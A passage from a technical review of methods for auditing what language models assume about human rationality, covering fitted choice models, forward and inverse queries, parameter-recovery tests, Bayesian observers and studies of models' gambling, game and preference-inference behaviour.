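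The fitted weights were close to the targets at the extremes. The average estimate of the altruism share in the games was 0.05 where it should have been 0, and 0.93 where it should have been 1. The fit did not separate intermediate profiles well, and those with money weights of one third and one half got estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The estimates also varied by game. For the person who cares only about the environment, the environmental weight should be 1, and the estimates were 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. In the common-pool game, taking less can both protect the stock and raise the player's own earnings, which may make a selfish player hard to tell from an environmentalist.

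On held-out situations, the full model predicted better than a perfect planner with the target weights. This is a weak test, because the planner's predictions are nearly certain and so score very badly whenever the language model does something else. The full model also did better, on all six measures in every game, than a stronger baseline that kept the target weights and refitted all the behavioural parameters. This suggests that the language models acted on somewhat different priorities from those in their instructions. Fitting only the weights, without the behavioural parameters, also made predictions worse.

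The fitted model carried over to other games reasonably well. Abels and colleagues used the parameters from one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. In most cases these predictions picked the right action at least as often as the perfect planner that knew the target weights. Parameters from the collective-risk game transferred best. So the parameters can describe behaviour beyond the questions used to fit them, at least among short games with the same partner rules and kinds of outcome.

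Even so, the paper concedes that its method "does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making". Suppose, for example, that each token given in a one-round public goods game returns 0.75 to the giver and 0.75 to the partner. A wholly selfish player with a β of 12 and a player with an altruism share of 0.1 and a β of 20 then have the same choice probabilities. For both, giving one more token is 0.74 times as likely as not giving it. Their choices can't distinguish them, but the prior on noise favours the mildly altruistic player by a factor of about 2.4, so the fit would lean towards altruism due to the prior alone.

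Raising the giver's own return to 0.95 separates the two players, because the selfish one still leans towards giving nothing while the other now leans towards giving all ten. The 500 situations vary these returns to make such differences visible. Varying them cannot identify a motive that the score leaves out, such as a liking for round numbers, which the fit can only represent as some mixture of altruism, noise and lapses.

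Because β depends on the scale of reward, comparing it across profiles is also risky. A person with a money weight of one third needs a β three times as high as a person with a money weight of 1 to choose the larger of two sums of money equally often.

### Planting known values in a stand-in

The 24 profiles can't test parameter recovery, because the researchers described the target weights in words, which the language model then interpreted. The intended weights of one third and one half both produced estimates near 0.48. The language model may have treated the two descriptions alike, or the method may be unable to tell the two weights apart. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a recovery test that would show which explanation is right.

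Such a test runs a short program, which follows the fitted rule with parameter values set in advance, through the same situations and the same fit as the language model. If the fit estimates a money weight of 0.33 for a program whose true weight is one third, and 0.50 for one whose true weight is one half, the blurring in the real results comes from the language models. If it estimates 0.48 for both, the blurring comes from the method, and the result is not evidence about language models. The auditor should repeat the test over the whole range of plausible values, since a method can recover a β of 1 well and a β of 10 badly.

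The stand-in should sometimes break the rule that the auditor intends to fit. Suppose a program has a β of 1 but answers at random 10% of the time. The auditor asks it equal numbers of questions with 1-point and 6-point differences, then fits a rule that has no lapses. The program takes the better option 71% of the time on the 1-point questions and 95% of the time on the 6-point questions. The best-fitting β is about 0.53, roughly half the planted value, because the rule can only account for the random answers to the easy 6-point questions by assuming more noise on every question. Asking more questions would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong estimate. An audit without this control could report that a language model assumes people are about twice as erratic as its answers to hard questions imply.

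Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, do report recovery for their own model of how people and language models weigh evidence. They generally recovered the planted values from simulated data, but the parameter for how quickly a player forgets was hard to estimate for players who chose almost at random (low β), as in the model of learning from gains and losses described earlier. These players' choices barely depend on the evidence, so they reveal little about how the players remember it. An auditor who finds a low β should therefore report wide ranges for the other parameters.

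### Choosing, acting a part and predicting

A language model can choose for itself, choose in the role of a person described in its instructions, or predict what another person will do. The fitted parameters mean something different in each case. Only the predictions are direct evidence of what the language model implicitly assumes about human rationality. Like some people, a language model might play selfishly but still predict that others will be generous.

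Even a language model's own choices may not have one stable set of parameters. With no profile, the three models that Abels and colleagues tested gave about equal weight to their own money and their partner's on 15 one-shot choice tasks, most of which economists had designed for human volunteers. In all three multi-round games, the models gave the partner's money almost no weight, even in the last round, where planning plays no part. An auditor who fits a language model's predictions on one-shot questions should likewise expect the parameters to change in other settings, and should include some questions that resemble the intended use.

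Liu and colleagues posed the same gambles in two of these three ways, using 9,831 problems from a collection of 13,006. Each problem offers two gambling machines with stated payoffs and probabilities, and at least 15 people had answered each one, five times apiece. The prompts asked which machine a person would choose, what percentage of people would choose each machine, or which machine the language model itself would choose. The five language models were Llama 3 in two sizes, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, all from 2024, so the results are for models of that generation.

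The table gives rank correlations for GPT-4 Turbo, the model that best predicted individual people's choices. The first two columns compare its answers with always choosing the machine that pays more on average, and the next two compare them with what people chose. "At once" means that the prompt allowed no explanation, and "reasoned" means that it asked for step-by-step thinking first.

| Question | Highest average payoff, at once | Highest average payoff, reasoned | People's choices, at once | People's choices, reasoned |
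|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which will this person choose? | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| What share of people will choose each? | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Which do you choose? | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the choice that had the higher average payoff, while GPT-4o's predictions, with reasoning, had a correlation of 0.94. The mean squared error between those predictions and the choice with the higher average payoff was 0.028. Because both are choices of one machine or the other, GPT-4o must have predicted the higher-paying machine in about 97% of the problems. Its predictions for a person had a correlation of 0.93 with its own choices, so asking in the third person hardly changed its answers.

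One appendix table gives 0.54 for GPT-4o with reasoning, which seems to contradict the headline figure. This is probably a copying error, because the first two numbers in that column match those in a neighbouring table of correlations with people. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with people of stated age and gender, the correlations with the highest average payoff were 0.96 or 0.97.

### What 0.94 does and does not measure

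The correlation is good evidence that these language models predicted more orderly behaviour than people show, but it does not give a noise level. When the models reasoned before answering, Liu and colleagues took a single answer per problem, because repeated answers had never varied in a trial on 1,000 problems. If answers also never vary when two machines differ by only a few cents, the fitted β has no upper limit, and the 3% of mismatches must come from bias or arithmetic errors. A full test would need the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, or a prompt that asks for percentages.

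The wording of the prompt favoured this result. It described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to calculate averages. That is a fair way to state a goal in a forward query, but the people in the original experiment had their own goals, which may have included avoiding the feeling of a loss. Some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 may therefore reflect a difference in goals. Rerunning the test without the stated goal, or with the person's attitude to risk included, would show how much.

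The bonus was also a complication. According to the prompt, the person would receive 10% of the outcome as a bonus, or nothing if the outcome was negative. Suppose machine A pays $3 for certain, and machine B pays $10 or loses $6 with equal probability. A has the higher average outcome, at $3 against $2, but B has the higher average bonus, at 50 cents against 30 cents, because the player doesn't have to cover the loss. Someone who worked this out and chose B would count as irrational by the measure Liu and colleagues used.

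Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, and they name this as a limitation. Faro and Rottenstreich (2006) found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves. GPT-4o may have made the same mistake or a larger one, and this experiment can't show which.

### Eighteen explanations for the quick answers

When GPT-4 Turbo answered at once, its predictions did not closely match either human or rational choices. To find out what pattern they did follow, Liu and colleagues fitted 18 existing models of choice to them. They scored each model by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted probabilities and GPT-4 Turbo's. Simple shortcuts, such as always avoiding the machine with the worst possible outcome, did badly, with errors between 0.18 and 0.21. A model that maximises the average payoff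 had an error of 0.16. Letting extra dollars count for less as the sums grow lowered the error to 0.114, so GPT-4 Turbo's predictions contain something like the diminishing returns that people show.

Adding a distorted view of probability, as in prospect theory, hardly improved the fit. The best model, at 0.098, mixes two ways of treating probability. The mixture usually contains one accurate treatment and one S-shaped distortion when fitted to people's choices, but when fitted to GPT-4 Turbo's predictions, it contained one accurate treatment and one that was almost flat, which gave every outcome nearly the same weight whatever its stated chance. Equal weights make the gamble used earlier, a 10% chance of 25 points against a sure 3, worth 12.5 points, so the predicted person takes it.

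Liu and colleagues interpret this as an expectation that people mostly act rationally but sometimes ignore the odds. But GPT-4 Turbo, with no room to calculate, may itself have sometimes failed to use the odds. Its own choices had almost the same correlations as its predictions, which fits this explanation at least as well as theirs. A fitted parameter alone can't distinguish an assumption about people from a limit of the language model. The paper also describes no held-out test for the 18 choice models, and the best-fitting one is flexible, so its lead over prospect theory deserves less weight than its lead over the shortcuts.

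In a small extra test, Liu and colleagues changed only the chooser, asking GPT-4o, with reasoning, to predict the choices of a monkey instead of a person. The predictions' correlation with the highest average payoff fell from about 0.97 to 0.87, and their correlation with people's actual choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63. So GPT-4o could predict less orderly behaviour when the description called for it, but its simulated monkeys were still far more consistent than the human volunteers. Without reasoning, the change brought the predictions no closer to human choices.

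### Forty-seven bags of sweets

Liu and colleagues use inverse queries in their second experiment, which adapts a study by Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017). Volunteers in that study saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular colour. For example, choosing a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four other colours is strong evidence of liking black, while taking the only bag on offer is no evidence. GPT-4 Turbo could not rank all 47 choices at once, so the researchers had every language model compare them in pairs, 1,081 for each complete ranking, and ranked the choices by the number of comparisons they won.

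With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the volunteers' ranking and at 0.95 with that of an ideal observer, who assumes that people follow the Boltzmann rule and applies Bayes' rule. The volunteers' ranking correlated at 0.98 with the ideal observer's. When the options were electric shocks instead of sweets, so the chooser was picking the least bad one, GPT-4o's correlations fell to 0.87 with people and 0.68 with the ideal observer. Without reasoning, its correlation with people on the sweets was 0.65.

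Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's assumption that others act rationally, an assumption that doesn't match how people themselves choose between gambles. The data support this conclusion for how the models rank choices by strength of evidence, but a ranking gives almost no information about β. Suppose a black sweet is worth either 3 or 1 to the chooser, every other sweet is worth 1, and an observer wants to know the black sweet's value. With a β of 1, choosing the black sweet over one other sweet favours the higher value by 1.8 to 1, and choosing it over two others together favours it by 2.7 to 1. With a β of 2, the ratios are 2.0 to 1 and 7.4 to 1. The ranking is the same for both values of β, but the second choice justifies much more confidence when β is 2.

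### Later models and their own choices

Later studies have fitted choice models to more recent language models' own choices, not to their predictions of others' behaviour. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave standard psychological tasks to five language models and 360 people. Two of the five, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025 and reason at length before answering. In one task, players draw cards from four decks and must learn which decks pay off in the long run. All five language models outscored the people, and the fitted choice rule gave all five a higher consistency parameter, the counterpart of β.

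In another task, the player is told the odds. A coin lies in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player picks a colour and decides how much to bet. All five language models nearly always picked the more common colour, even at six to four, when people often picked the other one. People bet cautiously at six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds. The fitted risk parameters showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to be more averse to risk than people, and the other three less so. Fitting only a single β would make all five look reliable and hide these differences.

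In the fit, all five language models also appeared to distort probabilities more than people do, treating likely events as even more likely. A player who always picks the majority colour when the split is six to four would produce that estimate. A player who sees the odds correctly and makes few mistakes might too, unless the rest of the task distinguishes the two.

Guiomar and colleagues study beliefs, which most choice models take as given. In their task, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Each red light multiplies the odds of that button against any other by 1.8, and each green light by 0.2. After three reds and a green from the same button, the exact odds are 1.17 times their starting value, so the button is still slightly favoured.

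The fitted model lets the player forget. If each past observation loses weight at a rate of 0.2 per round, the three reds count for 55%, 67% and 82% of their full value. The odds end at 0.66 times their starting value, and this player now suspects a different button. With a negative rate, the player is stubborn and early evidence counts most. A separate noise parameter sets how closely the final answer follows the player's belief. At 1, a player who gives a button a 60% chance names it 60% of the time, and as the parameter rises, the player comes closer to always naming the most probable button. This parameter has a natural unit because the values here are logarithms of probabilities, whereas β has none when the reward is in points.

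For all 38 players it was fitted to, the model predicted held-out choices better than the player's overall answer frequencies did. Each language model counts as a separate player at each reasoning setting. Longer reasoning moved the language models' forgetting rates towards zero and made their final answers sharper. People named the right button about 61% of the time, close to the best language models and not far below the 67.8% that perfect play achieves. People chose which buttons to press almost optimally, but lost 5.8 percentage points by drawing the wrong conclusion. Language models with extended reasoning lost 2.9 points by drawing the wrong conclusion and 5.1 points by choosing buttons poorly. Centaur, a family of language models further trained on human choices, did little better than chance.

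These studies do not show whether newer language models still predict that people will behave like near-perfect maximisers. Testing this would require fitting the same choice models to answers to third-person questions, for example by describing someone who has seen three reds and a green and asking which button they will name. Guiomar and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, as it played, and a study of predictions could do the same. In one game, the evidence switched from button C to button A near the end. The parameters fitted to the model's choices implied that it would follow the switch after long reasoning and stay with C after short reasoning. The internal activity moved from a pattern typical of C to one typical of A only after long reasoning. This match is a correlation from a single example game. Altering the activity and checking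 whether the choice changed accordingly would be a stronger test.

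## Showing the language model simulated agents whose goals and biases are known

The inverse method hides the agent's goal, which forward queries state. The auditor lets a simulated agent make some choices, describes them to a language model and asks what the agent wants. Because the auditor chose the agent's reward, they know the correct answer, which experiments with human gamblers can't provide. The auditor also chose the agent's beliefs, noise level, horizon and biases, so they can see which kinds of odd behaviour the language model explains correctly and which it mistakes for unusual preferences.

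### Running the test

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses 624 simulated travellers who choose flights. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each traveller has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, and always takes the flight with the highest weighted total. For example, one traveller has weights of −1 on price, −0.5 on duration and 0 on the rest. For this traveller, a flight with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.8 scores −0.6, and a flight with a price of 0.5 and a duration of 0.1 scores −0.55. The traveller takes the more expensive flight despite caring twice as much about price as about duration. A single choice can therefore be misleading about a traveller's preferences, so the language model has to combine several.

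In each of five rounds, the language model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the traveller chose. After every round, Qiu and colleagues also test it on 100 new sets of flights without telling it whether its answers are right.

Five choices may not settle what a traveller wants, so even a language model that learns everything it can from them may pick the wrong flight. To measure the best achievable score, Qiu and colleagues wrote an exact Bayesian observer, which keeps a probability for each of the 624 possible travellers and updates them all by Bayes' rule. It picked the traveller's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. No language model came close before further training. After five rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51%, GPT-4.1 Mini 42% and Google's small Gemma 2 9B 37%, where guessing would score 33%. Human volunteers who advised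 48 of the travellers scored 47%.

An exact observer still needs an assumption about how the agent chooses, so an auditor can build two observers that see the same choices but make different assumptions. An informed observer uses the agent's true noise level, horizon, beliefs and biases. A rationalist observer assumes that the agent has accurate beliefs, plans perfectly and almost never makes mistakes. If the language model's answers are closer to the rationalist's than the informed observer's, the language model probably shares the rationalist's assumptions. The same design works for scripted opponents in games, where the hidden setting is how deeply the opponent reasons.

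### Four agents that mislead a rationalist

A noisy agent sometimes picks a worse option by accident, and a rationalist treats the accident as a preference. Qiu and colleagues' observer is an extreme case, because it gives zero probability to any weights that would have led to a different flight. That is correct for their travellers, who never err. But if a traveller took the wrong flight 10% of the time, the observer would rule out the true weights in 41% of five-round conversations, and no later choice could bring them back. An observer with a finite β would only lower the probability of the true weights.

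The likely mistake about a short-sighted agent is to underestimate how much it values things beyond its horizon. Suppose a simulated agent can pick berries worth 3 points where it stands or walk six steps to an orchard where the apples are worth 10. It considers only four steps ahead, so it picks the berries. A rationalist with a β of 1, who started with even odds that the agent values apples at 10 or at 1, now favours the lower value by 967 to 1. If the auditor then moves the orchard to within three steps, the agent walks there, but this favours the higher value by only 8 to 1. After both choices, the rationalist still believes by about 115 to 1 that the agent cares little for apples. The informed observer knows that the orchard was at first beyond the agent's horizon, so it infers nothing about apples from the first choice.

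A falsely informed agent acts sensibly on a wrong belief. In one restaurant scene from Gelpí and colleagues, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant until they can see that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. An observer who forgets that the person could not see from the start that the Japanese restaurant was closed would conclude that they like Chinese food best and took a pointless walk. When Gelpí and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it assigned only 1.2% probability to the correct order of preference (Japanese, Chinese, Mexican) among 20 hypotheses. Two prompting methods that had it reason and reflect in several passes made it more confident that the person preferred Chinese food.

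The paper's own system, LAIP, combined GPT-4o's likelihoods by Bayes' rule and assigned the correct order a probability of 48.4%. In a matching scene, the person took the same walk, but the Japanese restaurant was open, so turning back made no sense for someone who liked it best. LAIP assigned that order only 0.3% in this scene, and a total of 41.8% to three hypotheses in which the person chooses at random, according to their plans, or by convenience.

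Time-inconsistent agents make plans they later abandon. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two hyperbolic discounters, a naive one called Alice and a sophisticated one called Beth, who have similar preferences and can eat at a vegetarian café or a donut shop. To illustrate how their choices differ, using invented numbers, suppose a donut is worth 10, the café is worth 25, and a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. One donut shop is three steps away in the opposite direction from the café. The short route to the café takes seven steps and passes a second donut shop after five, while a route that avoids it takes eight.

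At the start, Alice values the café at 25/8, or 3.1, and the nearer donut shop at 10/4, or 2.5, so she sets off for the café by the short route. At the door of the second donut shop, she values a donut at 10 and the café, two steps further on, at 8.3, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she takes the longer route, even though it lowers the café's initial value to 25/9, or 2.8.

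A rationalist has to put Alice's choice down to noise or a special liking for the second shop's donuts, because if she wanted a donut she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café she should have kept walking. The rationalist would correctly infer that Beth's goal was the café, but might wrongly conclude that she likes the longer street. An inverse query about Beth's favourite food could therefore miss the error, so the auditor should also ask why she took that route, or where she would go if the second donut shop closed.

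### Reading a noise level off the answers

The inverse method can also produce a number for β. Suppose there are two possible goals, equally likely at the start. Under one, the first option is worth D more than the second, and under the other it is worth D less. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule gives a choice of the first option a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−βD)) if the agent holds the first goal, and 1/(1 + exp(βD)) if it holds the other. Dividing one by the other gives exp(βD), so each choice multiplies the odds by that factor or divides them by it. If n is the number of choices that support the first goal minus the number that oppose it, then

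log-odds of the first goal = β · D · n

Suppose the options differ by 2 points, and the language model gives the first goal a probability of 73%, 88% and 95% after one, two and three choices that support it. The log-odds are then about 1, 2 and 3. Each choice adds about 1, so the implied β is about 0.5.

The auditor should ask at several values of n and fit a line, so that the language model's prior can be separated from the evidence it takes from the choices. The prior is the line's height at n = 0, meaning how likely the model thinks the goal is before seeing any choices. When Qiu and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro about travellers it had not yet seen, its answers leaned towards a preference for cheap, short and early flights. Estimating β from a single answer about a price-conscious traveller would therefore count the prior as evidence from the choices and give too high a value. Gemma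 2 9B was also less accurate for travellers whose tastes were further from its prior, by about 10 percentage points per unit of distance between the two sets of normalised weights.

The points may not fall on a line. Many answers are likely to stop at a round number such as 95%, even where the evidence justifies more. A language model that assumes a β of 1 should be almost certain after three supporting choices between options 2 points apart, but if it reported 95%, it would appear to have a β of 0.49. A model that reports 73% after the first choice and again after the fifth would appear to have a β of 0.5 at first and 0.1 at the end. The apparent β falls because the model has stopped using the evidence, not because it assumes people have become more erratic, and no value of β describes its answers. Small values of D and n avoid the ceiling, and the shape of the curve shows whether the model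 is still using the evidence.

Sequences of mixed choices provide another check. According to the formula, four choices for a goal and one against should have the same effect as three for and none against, but this holds only if the observer is sure of β. Suppose the observer thinks the agent's β is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1, and the options are again 2 points apart. Three choices in a row then give odds of 17 to 1, while four for and one against give 10 to 1, because the choice against the goal is evidence that β is low. If a language model's answers follow this pattern, the auditor should report its assumed noise level as a range, not as a single β.

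The questions must ask for probabilities, because a ranking by strength of evidence, as in the 47 choices between bags of sweets, gives no log-odds to fit.

### Comparing inverse answers with forward ones

The auditor can compare this estimate with the one from the forward answers. The inverse answers in the example above imply a β of 0.5. If the same language model's forward answers imply a β of 1, and the ranges around the two estimates don't overlap, the model treats people as fairly reliable when it predicts their choices and as erratic when it explains them. A correction fitted to its predictions would make its explanations worse.

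Faulty updating could produce the same gap, since a language model may make consistent assumptions about how people act and still combine the evidence badly. To separate errors in updating from errors in the assumptions, Gelpí and colleagues ran each of seven language models five times on each of ten scripted walks through the restaurant scene, and compared the conclusions with those of their ideal observer. In one condition, the language model supplied the likelihood of each move and a program applied Bayes' rule, so any error must lie in the likelihoods. In another, the language model was given the prior and a table of its own likelihoods, and did the updating itself. In a third, it was given the hypotheses and the moves and answered directly.

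| Language model | Its likelihoods, exact updating | Its likelihoods, its own updating | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | not run |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.11 |

The numbers are correlations with the ideal observer's probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 produced useful likelihoods but updated on them badly. GPT-4o did both steps well, but its direct answers correlated only weakly with the ideal observer's. This is the clearest sign of inconsistency in the study, because GPT-4o's own predictions of how people move, combined correctly, imply conclusions that it does not reach when asked directly. A general instruction to think step by step raised the correlation of its direct answers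 only to 0.26. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and models trained to reason at length may do better.

Correlations can hide differences in confidence, so Gelpí and colleagues also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For GPT-4o it was 0.015 with exact updating and 0.112 for direct answers. On a question with two possible goals, 0.015 is roughly the distance between an answer of 88% and an answer of 75%. GPT-4o's likelihoods were close, but not identical, to those of an observer who expects a random move 1% of the time, and the divergence does not show which was more confident. The scripted walks also do not test noisier agents, because the researchers wrote every path by hand and never varied how often the walker errs.

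In a related check, Qiu and colleagues asked the language model both to recommend a flight and to rate the traveller's preferences, for example on a scale of 1 to 5 for price. A separate program then worked out which flight those ratings implied. If the model based its ratings and recommendations on the same beliefs about the traveller, both would lead to the same flight. The table gives the results after five rounds. Two random picks among three flights would agree 33% of the time.

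| Adviser | Recommendation correct | Flight implied by ratings correct | The two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 47% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% |
| Human volunteers | 47% | 45% | 42% |

Most of the language models had better information about the traveller than they used in their recommendations. The human volunteers were no more consistent, so low consistency isn't unique to language models.

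In a follow-up relevant to forward queries, Qiu and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B in words what the traveller wanted, using the exact observer's estimate, and its recommendations were still correct only 38% of the time. Gemma, a small model, probably could not weigh four features at once, but an auditor who fitted β to those answers would get a value near zero and might report that it assumes travellers choose almost at random. Asking about flights that differ in only one feature would help distinguish these explanations.

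### Travellers who make mistakes

Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned three small language models on conversations in which the exact observer made the recommendations. This raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy after five rounds from 37% to 76%. Fine-tuning it instead on the correct answers, which don't show the observer's early uncertainty, raised its accuracy only to 61%. When the model was trained on the observer's recommendations, its own ratings and recommendations agreed 81% of the time.

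Qiu and colleagues then had the simulated travellers choose a flight other than their best one with a set probability. When this probability was between 10% and 60%, the trained Gemma predicted the travellers' choices better than the exact observer that had taught it, probably because the observer's rule treats every choice as proof of what the traveller prefers. The result was similar with real people. They asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose among flights, and the choices often did not fit the stated preferences. The observer's accuracy dropped well below 81%, and the language models it had trained were more accurate.

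An observer can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be a poor standard if its likelihood model is wrong for the agent. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested Qiu and colleagues' trained models on travellers who made one or three of their choices at random. On the fifth round, the exact observer picked the flight that matched the traveller's true preferences 81% of the time with no random choices, 68% with one and 42% with three. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a random choice carries no information about preferences. But a traveller who made three random choices had also made at least one genuine choice before the fifth recommendation, and one genuine choice was enough for 58% accuracy in Qiu and colleagues' test. The observer probably lost the rest by treating random choices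 as evidence of preferences.

Tsvilodub and colleagues mainly score a language model by how often it makes the same recommendation as the exact observer. Gemma did so 84% of the time after training on the observer's recommendations and 69% after training on the correct answers. One random choice by the traveller made no significant difference, but three lowered both figures. This agreement is a good measure of skill when travellers are careful, but it is hard to interpret when they make three random choices, because the observer itself is then wrong more often than not. An informed observer, whose likelihoods include the true rate of random choices, would be a better standard.

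The study also reports a β of about 4, which describes how firmly the language model commits to its own recommendation. Gemma's two trained versions gave their chosen flight an average probability of 74% and 72%, while the observer, with its own β set at 1, gave 46%. Of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, a β of 4 brought the observer's probabilities closest to theirs. When two flights differ by 0.25 in expected value, a β of 1 gives the better one a probability of 56% and a β of 4 gives it 73%. An auditor could easily misread this β as a measure of how reliably the model expects travellers to choose. To measure that, the auditor would have to see how far one more choice by a traveller shifts the model's beliefs.

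Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated those beliefs from the models' internal activity. They trained linear probes to recover the observer's probabilities for each preference, then passed the recovered beliefs to an explicit choice rule. For the model trained on the observer, this rule matched the observer's recommendations 86% of the time, barely above the model's own 84%. For the model trained on correct answers, the rule raised the match from 69% to 78%, so that model's internal activity, too, contained information that its recommendations didn't reflect.

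They also replaced part of the internal activity with a pattern typical of a traveller with a strong preference, such as one for low prices. The observer-trained version's recommendations mostly changed when the new belief implied a different recommendation and otherwise stayed the same, with a balanced accuracy of 77%. The other version scored 52%, close to chance. This goes beyond correlation, because it shows that changing the belief can change the recommendation. Neither this study nor Qiu and colleagues' varied the travellers' horizon, discounting or knowledge of the flights, so both test only one of the four kinds of agent described above.

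### Recovering a known utility function

The agent's goal need not be one of a short list. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked language models to recover the exact parameters of a formula that economists use for tastes:

U = (Σ aᵢ · xᵢʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the quantity of each good in a basket, aᵢ is the weight on that good, and r controls the taste for variety. With equal weights of 0.5 and an r of 1, nine apples are worth 4.5, and four apples with four pears are worth 4, so the agent takes the nine apples. If r is 0.5, the nine apples are worth 2.25 and the mixed basket is still worth 4. The language model sees pairs of baskets, learns which basket in each pair has the higher utility, and must estimate the weights and r. The score is 1 minus the typical size of its errors (the root mean square error).

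When the researchers chose the pairs at random, an algorithm for Bayesian inference kept improving as the number of observations rose from 2 to 100, but GPT-4o soon stopped improving. Human readers examined 20 of GPT-4o's failures on this task and judged that in 16 it had neglected the observations or drawn a generic conclusion without checking them. Qiu and colleagues also found no improvement when they extended Gemma 2 9B's interaction with a traveller from five rounds to 30. This kind of plateau produces the falling estimates of β described earlier.

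GPT-4o did better when it could choose which baskets to compare, in up to 50 rounds after ten random observations. To check whether its questions were simply more informative, Geng and colleagues showed the same questions and answers to another copy of GPT-4o, which did worse than the copy that chose the questions. Part of the benefit therefore came from forming a guess and testing it. An auditor who wants to measure what a language model assumes about people, rather than how well it handles a long list of data, could let it choose the agent's next decision problem. But different models would then see different evidence, so the auditor would have to rerun the informed observer on each model's questions.

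Choices in this test always follow the utility function, and the prompt doesn't have to mention a person. The test measures how well a language model can infer a reward from choices. That ability limits what any inverse query can show, but the test doesn't estimate β.

### Scoring whole trajectories

Adding up the probabilities that a language model gives to simulated agents' actions is nearly always the wrong way to find which agent best matches the language model's assumptions about people. In this method, the auditor generates trajectories from many agents, from random to perfect, instead of asking questions, and picks the agent with the highest total.

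Suppose the language model assumes that people take the better of two options 88% of the time. A perfect maximiser always takes the better option, so its average log-likelihood per choice is ln(0.88), or −0.13. An agent that takes the better option 88% of the time sometimes picks the other one, and each of those choices has a log-likelihood of ln(0.12), or −2.12. Its average is 0.88 × (−0.13) + 0.12 × (−2.12), or −0.37. The perfect maximiser therefore has the higher average log-likelihood, although the other agent behaves exactly as the language model assumes.

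Any language model that leans towards the better option, even slightly, will give its best score to the perfect maximiser. If the model assumed that agents choose the better option 62% of the time, the perfect maximiser would still score −0.48 and an agent that matched the assumption would score −0.66. This is because an agent's score depends on how predictable it is as well as on how well it fits the assumption. An auditor who ranked agents by this score would report that every such model expects perfect rationality.

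The remedy is to subtract the agent's entropy, the part of the score that comes from the agent's own randomness. The entropy is the average log-loss of an observer who knows the agent's true probabilities. The remainder is the divergence, which is zero only when the assumed probabilities match the agent's. The table gives the figures for a language model that assumes 88%.

| How often the agent takes the better option | Average log-likelihood | Agent's entropy | Divergence |
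|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.12 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 62% | −0.88 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 88% | −0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 98% | −0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100% | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

With simulated agents, the correction takes no extra work, because the program that generates the choices also computes their probabilities. Without sampling actions, the auditor can calculate the divergence between the agent's probabilities and the language model's at each decision point, then average it over the situations the agent would reach. Totaling scores over a whole trajectory adds a further distortion, because an erratic agent usually takes more steps to reach its goal and each step lowers the total.

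Comparing several language models on a single agent's choices doesn't require the correction, because the agent's entropy is the same for every model and cancels out. The entropy of human choices isn't known in advance. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same people the same question several times, but one answer per person to each question isn't enough to tell whether people choose erratically or have stable tastes that differ from person to person.

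## Games against opponents whose depth of reasoning is known

In a game, unlike in the earlier tests with gambles and flights, the best move depends on what the other players will do, so a language model's moves are evidence of what it expects from them. A model that plays the best reply to a careless opponent has probably assumed that its opponent is careless, and an auditor who scripts the opponent knows whether that assumption is right.

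### Guessing two-thirds of the average

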